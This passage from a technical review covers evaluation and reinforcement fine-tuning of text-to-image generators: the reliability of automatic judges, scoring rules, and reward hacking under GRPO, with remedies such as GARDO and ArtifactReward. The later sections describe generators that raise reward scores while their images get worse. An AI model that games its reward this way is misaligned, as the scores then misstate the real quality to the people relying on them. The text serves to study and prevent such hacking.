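| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| One object | 3 | 3 |
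| Total | 227 | 190 |

If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the system's score should have been about 98% instead of 90%. However, no person checked GPT-5.5's verdicts, and the audit did not look for wrong images that GenEval had passed. The audit's 84% is a share of the images GenEval rejected, not of all correct images.

Checkers that use newer detectors can also miss requirements that an image meets. EPIC's checker combines a recent detector with similarity scores, depth estimates and a few questions to a vision-language model. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 1,000 of its decisions. When the checker marked a requirement as met, GPT-5.6 Sol did too 92% of the time. But the checker confirmed only 62% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as met, and only 37% of those about actions and who performs them.

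### What counts as the right number

GenEval requires the exact number of objects on counting prompts, but only at least one of each requested object on other prompts. Mun and colleagues record each number in a prompt as either an exact count or a minimum. Some papers give partial credit instead. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), for example, describes its GenEval counting score with the partial-credit formula that Flow-GRPO uses as a training reward.

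The table applies the three rules to the prompt "four dogs".

| Dogs in the image | At least four | Exactly four | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A model that always draws three dogs would score 75% under partial credit and zero under the other two rules. The choice of scoring rule can also change how much training appears to improve a model. Flow-GRPO training raised the pass rate by 40 percentage points when Zhang and Liu required the exact number of every object, but by 30 points on the same images under GenEval's own rules.

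### Checklist judges

For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues developed a checklist score called Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model answers one question about each element of the prompt, and the score uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean is meant to show whether the whole image is right, because one low probability reduces it more than it reduces the arithmetic mean.

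Suppose an image has four elements with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The arithmetic mean is 0.73 and the geometric mean is:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/4) = 0.62

A person who saw that the fourth element was wrong would fail the image. This helps explain why the automatic GenEval 2 scores in the table, which use the geometric mean, are 3 to 14 points above the human ones. Soft-TIFA is better at ranking images. It scored a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAscore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt, and 91.6% for TIFA, an older checklist method.

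Vision-language judges also become less reliable as new generators appear. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of the Qwen judge, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAscore, each version agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Agreement declined less with Soft-TIFA, perhaps because small questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image, but it could still drift over a longer period.

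On the 1,200 UniGenBench++ items, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority 86% of the time, only 3 points better than always answering "yes". Chance agreement between Gemini and the majority was about 0.70, which gives:

kappa = (0.86 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.53

The newer GPT-5.6 did slightly better, with 87% and a kappa of 0.56. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that many benchmarks use, reached only 76% and a kappa of 0.21.

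Gemini's errors are more worrying for training than its overall accuracy suggests. It rejected 95 of the 992 items that people accepted (about 10%), but accepted 73 of the 208 that people rejected (35%). A generator trained on these judgments would often be rewarded for mistakes. More than half of the 168 disagreements involved combined conditions, logic, spatial relations or actions, and another fifth were borderline cases.

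Many of these errors cancel out when ranking generators. Gemini's ranking of the ten generators had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking (1 means the same order), and even the weak Qwen judge reached 0.90. A judge can therefore be good enough for a leaderboard and still give unreliable rewards for individual images.

The form of the question also affects how well automatic judges match people. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring one image at a time with choosing between two. On image generation, Qwen3-VL 8B predicted people's choices 49.1% of the time when it scored images separately and 60.5% when it compared them directly. Its verdicts from direct comparisons also changed less when the researchers repeated the test.

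When the judge was allowed to declare ties, it did so in nearly 40% of cases where people had a clear favourite. Li and colleagues therefore make it choose one image, then show it the same two in reverse order. If it picks a different image the second time, they record a tie. For image editing, rankings built this way had a correlation of 0.86 with a public leaderboard, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on separate scores. That comparison covers only seven models, and the separate scores came from a different judge.

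Most checklists cover only faithfulness. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained two small judges to assess faithfulness and image quality separately. For faithfulness, the judge writes questions from the prompt. For quality, it lists the objects and relations in the image and checks whether each looks realistic and well formed. They report that, across 11 benchmarks, the judges' scores correlate better overall with human judgments than those of earlier evaluators. The training examples came from a larger vision-language model and included no human ratings, so the small judges may have learned the larger model's mistakes.

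### Preference scores and strong guidance

Researchers test learned preference scores on pairs of images for which people have already chosen a favourite. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the specialised model VisionReward matched people's choices on image generation 66.4% of the time. Another, UnifiedReward, matched them 64.2% of the time when it scored each image separately and 67.0% when it compared the two directly. Taste varies, so even human experts often fail to predict users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues' experts, tested on a different set of votes, were right 68% of the time.

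A bias towards one kind of image is a bigger problem than random error, because averaging over many images does not remove it. *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates such a bias by changing the guidance scale, ω, in the usual formula:

guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + ω × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

When ω is too large, colours become oversaturated and other defects appear. Raising ω from 5.5 to 20 made SDXL's image of an astronaut riding a horse visibly worse, but the image's HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.60. On a larger set of prompts, HPSv2, ImageReward and the CLIP score all rose over this range, while PickScore and an aesthetic score did not rise steadily.

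The study then tested eight published or newly designed changes to sampling, several of which strengthen guidance as a side effect. It first compared each with ordinary SDXL, then with SDXL at a matching guidance scale. The table shows HPSv2 win rates for four of the changes on 3,200 prompts.

| Method | Against ordinary SDXL | Against SDXL with matched guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 91% | 72% |
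| CFG++ | 83% | 66% |
| TDG | 67% | 47% |
| APG | 18% | 19% |

The researchers designed TDG to show how easily a method can raise these scores, and its advantage disappears when guidance is equal. APG, which is meant to reduce oversaturation, loses heavily on HPSv2 in both comparisons.

*Guidance Matters* suggests that preference models learned this bias from people's liking for vivid colours. This is plausible, but the experiments vary guidance without isolating colour. The main comparisons also use automatic scores, so they do not show when people would start to prefer the less saturated image. Part of the increase in scores may reflect a real improvement, since stronger guidance also makes images more faithful to the prompt. SDXL's overall GenEval score was 55.8% at the usual setting and between 56.1% and 59.6% at the eight higher ones.

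A fair test of fine-tuning should report the guidance scale and compare the trained model with the base model at several values of it. Otherwise, readers may credit training with an effect that a user could get by changing the guidance scale alone.

### Testing a model with its own reward

A metric that people have validated can stop being valid once a model trains on it. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct images and 35% of wrong ones, roughly Gemini's rates on UniGenBench++. A model that is right half the time then scores:

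0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 35% = 62.5%

Training can raise this score by producing more correct images or by producing wrong images that the judge is more likely to accept. If the judge accepts 70% of the wrong images after training, the score rises to 80% even though no more images are correct. The original validation results can't be used to detect this, because they measured the judge's errors on images from other models.

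The easiest way to check a gain in an automatic score is to use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from the official Qwen judge and from InternVL, a model from a different family that answers the same questions. A gain is suspect if only the Qwen score rises, and more credible if both do. However, two vision-language models may make the same mistakes, and both will miss anything the questions leave out.

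An independent test also needs prompts that were not used to train the model or to choose which saved version to publish. People should judge images from both the base model and the trained one without knowing which is which.

The results for EPIC show why human judgments are still necessary. EPIC edits images after generation and does not train the generator, but it has a similar problem because it keeps revising images until they pass its own checker. On the DrawBench prompts, it raised the VQAscore from 0.856 to 0.896. Mun and colleagues also asked people to compare its images with those from four alternatives, including the unaided generator, using 800 pairs with three ratings each. Counting ties as half, they found no significant difference in faithfulness or quality. With about 200 pairs per comparison, the study could have missed a small improvement, but it doesn't confirm the one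 the automatic score suggested.

### A test protocol for counting

A test of whether fine-tuning has improved counting would mark an image correct only if it shows exactly the requested number of the named object.

The 200 prompts should combine each of 40 objects with each number from two to six. Half of the objects should be absent from the fine-tuning prompts, and some should be outside the detector's vocabulary. None of the 200 prompts should appear in training.

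The base model and the trained model should each generate four images per prompt, using the same four seeds and guidance scale, for a total of 1,600 images. The seeds should be fixed in advance, and every image should be kept.

Three raters should see each image, in random order and without being told which model made it. "How many dogs are there?" is a better question than "Are there four dogs?" because it doesn't suggest the answer. Raters should judge separately whether the dogs are well formed. At the 60 cents per set of answers that Ghosh and colleagues paid, the 4,800 sets would cost $2,880.

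The objects in some images cannot be counted, for example because two dogs merge into one. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) uses a judge that first checks whether an image is valid for counting, and rejects it if the object is missing, malformed or unclear. Raters can be given the same option. Rejected images should stay in the total as failures, or a model could improve its score by producing more of them.

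An image is correct if at least two raters give the requested number. The main result is the share of correct images, reported separately for each number and for practised and new objects. The average counting error is also useful because it shows whether a model is usually off by one or far off. The chance of at least one correct image in four should have its own column.

A detector and a vision-language judge can then score the same images. Their rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection should be calculated separately for the base model and the trained model. If the rates hold steady, the judge can extend the test to thousands of new prompts, with a correction for its errors:

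estimated share correct = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of correct images that the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong images that it accepts. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.35, a score of 70% means that about 64% of the images are correct.

**Error bars.** The four images for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 800 images per model hold less information than 800 independent ones. If the correlation within a prompt is 0.5, the equivalent number is:

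800 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 320

For a model that is right half the time, the 95% margin is then about ±5.5 percentage points instead of ±3.5. Adding prompts would reduce the margin faster than adding seeds.

The margin for the improvement itself comes from resampling the prompts. Each resample is 200 prompts drawn at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, with all eight images for each prompt kept together. The interval to report is the middle 95% of the differences between the two models across 10,000 resamples. Wang and colleagues resample prompts in the same way to put intervals on their rankings.

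Training the model three times from different random starts would give at least a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance, and the report should show all three results.

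## When the score rises and the image gets worse

When a judge ranks image generators, some of its mistakes average out. They stop averaging out when a generator is trained to raise the judge's score, because training makes high-scoring images more common, including those that score high by mistake.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition from earlier work. They call a reward hackable if a model can reach the highest possible score and still do worse than the base model on the true goal.

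### How optimisation magnifies a scoring error

The best solution under a KL penalty, which is also the starting point for DPO, shows how a small error in the reward grows. For two images A and B made for the same prompt:

p(A) / p(B) = p_base(A) / p_base(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose image A shows a sign in huge letters on a blank background, and image B shows a pleasant shop front with the same words in smaller letters. People prefer B, but the text-recognition software misreads one small letter, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9. If the base model makes both equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model makes A 2.7 times as often as B. If β is 0.02, it makes A about 150 times as often.

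He et al. identify two sources of such errors. A reward model trained on human choices is reliable only for images like those in its training data, and optimisation can lead the generator to produce images unlike them. A rule-based reward, such as an object detector or text-recognition software, measures only a few properties, so the others can deteriorate without lowering the score.

The decline may not be visible at first. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on a preference model alone, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same pattern with a Human Preference Score. Its remedy is to make the reward less sensitive to small changes in the image and the model's weights.

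### Four rewards on one generator

The most direct comparison of rewards is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by removing noise. They tracked eight scores during each run of about 3,000 steps.

| Reward used in training | Effect on the scores | Effect on the images |
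|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score (HPS) | HPS and beauty rose, object detection and faithfulness fell | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, objects less accurate |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Its own score rose, preference, beauty and image quality fell | Bare scenes centred on the requested objects |
| A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge faithfulness | Its own score rose, preference, beauty and image quality fell | Bare scenes centred on the requested objects |
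| HPS and the detector together | Smaller and steadier gains | Colours still oversaturated |

All four runs also produced structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body fused with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalised them. The paper plots only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

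The images may have improved overall even though some scores fell. The researchers also tested the models on WISE, a benchmark that requires general knowledge. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. For the smaller Janus-Pro (1 billion parameters), all three grades rose whichever reward was used in training, so training improved its images on this test despite the faults.

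The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, gives a clearer case of reward hacking. Training it on HPS raised beauty from 55.3 to 65.3 out of 100, but lowered realism from 54.7 to 47.5 and consistency from 43.4 to 41.6. Perhaps a stronger base model has more realism and consistency to lose. These scores come from a single automatic judge, and the study reports no human ratings of the trained models.

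### Can the rewards recognise a flawed image?

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair with the same prompt. People had judged one image in each pair free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A good reward should score the clean image higher. In the last column of the table, a tie counts as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
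|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward (the researchers' own) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Faithfulness judge used in training | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the 53% for HPS could easily come from guessing. The detector reached only 58% because it gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. In the other 59, it favoured the clean image 46 times. The detector still identifies a dog with a duplicated leg as a dog, so training on its score does nothing to discourage the extra leg.

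### An artifact judge built from 200 images

ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen instruction. The researchers did not change its weights. They started with a simple question about whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts, then improved the wording automatically with about 200 labelled images:

1. The model answers the current question for the labelled images.
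2. A program collects examples that it got wrong.
3. A language model suggests what was wrong with the question and writes new versions.
4. The program keeps the versions that give the most probability to the correct labels, and the cycle repeats.

One resulting instruction asks the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects. The reward is the probability of a "no" answer:

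r = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75. The main text does not say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to write the instruction. If they overlap, the 80% accuracy is probably too high.

The researchers then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table gives GPT-4o's WISE grades out of 100.

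| Reward used in training | Realism, 1 billion | Beauty, 1 billion | Realism, 7 billion | Beauty, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.5 | 37.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| HPS | 45.2 | 61.2 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| HPS with ArtifactReward | 57.6 | 54.7 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| Detector | 41.0 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| Detector with ArtifactReward | 55.5 | 50.7 | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| HPS and detector | 48.1 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
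| HPS and detector with ArtifactReward | 57.7 | 52.1 | 64.7 | 58.8 |

Realism rose in every comparison, but beauty fell when HPS was one of the rewards, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The smaller model also scored slightly higher overall on a second benchmark, with two other automatic judges, when ArtifactReward was included.

ArtifactReward did not fully restore faithfulness. For the larger model trained on HPS, consistency rose from 41.6 to 42.6, still below the base model's 43.4. ArtifactReward also scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer training with it could make that kind of image more common.

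### When clipping fails to limit the updates

Errors in the reward do the most damage when nothing limits how strongly training optimizes the generator for that reward. GRPO limits this by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities, but Wang and colleagues found in *GRPO-Guard* that clipping hardly works in flow-matching models because the ratios tend to fall below 1.

The clipping range in their experiments puts the limits at 0.9999 and 1.0001. Suppose the ratios at one step have a standard deviation of 0.00005. If they average 1, about 2% fall outside each limit. If the average drops to 0.9999, half fall below the lower limit and almost none reach the upper one.

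Updates for images with positive advantages therefore almost never reach their limit, while updates for images with negative advantages stop too early. In Wang and colleagues' measurements of Flow-GRPO, no ratio rose above the upper limit at any step, and many fell below the lower limit at the last step alone.

Their correction replaces the logarithm of the ratio:

corrected log ratio = σ × √h × [log ratio + (shift)² / (2σ²h)] = −shift × ε

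The shift is how far the update has moved the centre of the predicted next picture, σ is the noise level, h is the step size and ε is the random noise. The added term moves the average back to zero. Multiplying by σ√h removes most of the difference in spread between noisy and nearly clean pictures, so one clipping range works for every step. Wang and colleagues also divide each step's update by h. Together, the two changes reduced the variation in update size between steps from about twentyfold to about 2.5-fold.

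The table compares ordinary GRPO with the corrected version after the same number of training steps. The independent score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and the base model's score is 1.

| Generator and training reward | Training score: ordinary | Training score: corrected | Independent score: ordinary | Independent score: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 94% | 95% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
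| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 94% | 93% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], GenEval | 80% | 81% | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], text | 90% | 89% | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In four of the five rows, ordinary training lowered the independent score, and the correction recovered most or all of the loss in three of them. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion trained on GenEval, quality remained 11% below the base model's, so faulty clipping explains only part of the damage. Janus-Pro is further evidence of this, because its images still developed faults even though it chooses from a fixed set of image pieces and does not have the probability formula that causes this bias.

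The PickScore row also shows a weakness in the independent score, which rose well above 1 under ordinary training even though the published images have distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across different seeds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself.

Later papers look for a more principled limit. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) studies the same problems with the ratio. It calls GRPO-Guard's solution an empirical adjustment and instead derives a budget for each step from the sampler's equations. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) replaces ratio clipping with a direct limit on the divergence between the old and new models.

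### Penalising only the suspicious images

A KL penalty works whether or not the clipping does, but it slows learning because it also discourages real improvements. He and colleagues designed GARDO to apply the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image in a batch, they compare its rank under the training reward with its ranks under two other scorers:

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the training reward − average share it beats on the other scorers

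The other scorers are ImageReward and the aesthetic score. If an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 15% on one of these scorers and 25% on the other (an average of 20%), its suspicion is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. GARDO penalises only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total, and trains on the rest without the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the frozen reference copy with the current model whenever the two drift too far apart, or after a set number of steps, so that the penalty doesn't block further progress. To protect variety, it multiplies each image's advantage, if positive, by the distance to the most similar image in the group. An advantage of 1.5 becomes 0.6 for an image at a distance of 0.4, and 0.15 for a near-copy at 0.1.

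He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps. In the table, variety is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63% | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 94% | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on every image | 81% | 10.17 | 21.7 |
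| GARDO without the variety adjustment | 95% | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score, but accuracy was 14 points lower after the same number of steps. GARDO lost no accuracy and recovered most of the lost quality, although its HPSv3 score remained slightly below the base model's. It also improved counting beyond the range used in training. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the model trained with GARDO drew exactly ten in 38% of images, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty, 9% with a strong penalty and 1% for the base model.

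The third row shows the effect of a simpler change, which is to stop dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO normally does this, and it can magnify trivial differences. If four images score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the best one gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Leaving out the division helped a little, but quality remained far below the base model's.

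GARDO depends on its two extra scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. On Hong and colleagues' image pairs, the aesthetic score was higher for the clean image only 42% of the time and ImageReward 68%, so GARDO may not flag an image with a duplicated limb. The comparison also uses both scorers among its quality tests, so the HPSv3 and PickScore results are better evidence.

Replacing the reference copy may also have a drawback, because the model is then no longer permanently tied to the base model. When He and colleagues extended GARDO's text training from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval accuracy fell from 65% to 60%. The declines are small, and a longer run would show whether they continue.

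### Combining several rewards

Another remedy is to reward more of the qualities that matter. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on GenEval alone often produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding other rewards reduced and delayed the problem, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if training lasted long enough, so the paper also recommends stopping early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* objects that early stopping doesn't remove the causes of reward hacking.

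Extra rewards also compete with the main one. In tests by He and colleagues, a model trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward learned to write text much more slowly than one trained with GARDO. Adding rewards doesn't fix a fault that none of them detects. Janus-Pro still produced duplicated and fused objects when trained with both HPS and the detector, so Hong and colleagues added a judge for that fault. Ban and colleagues' veto avoids creating another target, but someone has to identify the fault before the veto can be applied.

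### Keeping the images varied

Even a reward that never scores a bad image above a good one can reduce variety. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues show that small differences in reward compound under GRPO, much as they do in repeated reward-weighted training, until one composition replaces the others.

Their bonus for unusual images counteracts this. A program sorts the images for one prompt into clusters of similar images, and each image in a cluster of n receives a bonus proportional to √(N / n), where N is the total number of images for that prompt. If 18 of 24 elephants face the camera and 6 appear from the side, the factor is 1.15 for the frontal views and 2.0 for the side views. In one of their training runs, a rare side view appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept such views from disappearing.

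They also found that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety, but the usual KL penalty is weakest there because its formula divides by the noise level squared. They removed that division and applied the new penalty only to the first four steps.

The 13–18% gain in variety is relative to Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, which was left out because it would have slowed the baseline too much for a comparison at equal quality. The gain therefore does not show whether the method preserves more variety than an ordinary KL penalty would. The main results also omit the base model's variety score, so they do not show how much of its variety remained after fine-tuning.

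*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu and colleagues, lists other approaches. D²-Align comes with a benchmark for measuring this kind of collapse, and DisCo penalises group pictures in which the faces look too similar.

### Why Flow-GRPO reported very little hacking

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues reported that "very little reward hacking occurred", but three later studies, *GRPO-Guard*, *GARDO* and *DiverseGRPO*, used their method as the example of what goes wrong. Different training settings explain most of this apparent conflict. Liu and colleagues' claim is about models trained with a KL penalty, whose strength they tuned for each task. The failing baselines in the three later studies had no KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues had seen the same failures when they removed theirs.

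Liu and colleagues measured image quality with averages of automatic scores, including the aesthetic score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. On the 202 image pairs, none of these was right more than 68% of the time. They can detect a general collapse, as they did without the penalty, but could easily miss an increase in fused objects or extra limbs. An average can also hide the occasional hacking that Liu and colleagues still saw on certain prompts.

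Their claim about variety is harder to defend, because Zhang and Liu found that the public model trained with the penalty had clearly lost variety, even among correct images.

The penalty evidently prevented the severe damage seen without it. No study described here has had people count small structural faults in the penalised model's images before and after training, so it is unknown whether the penalty prevented those too.
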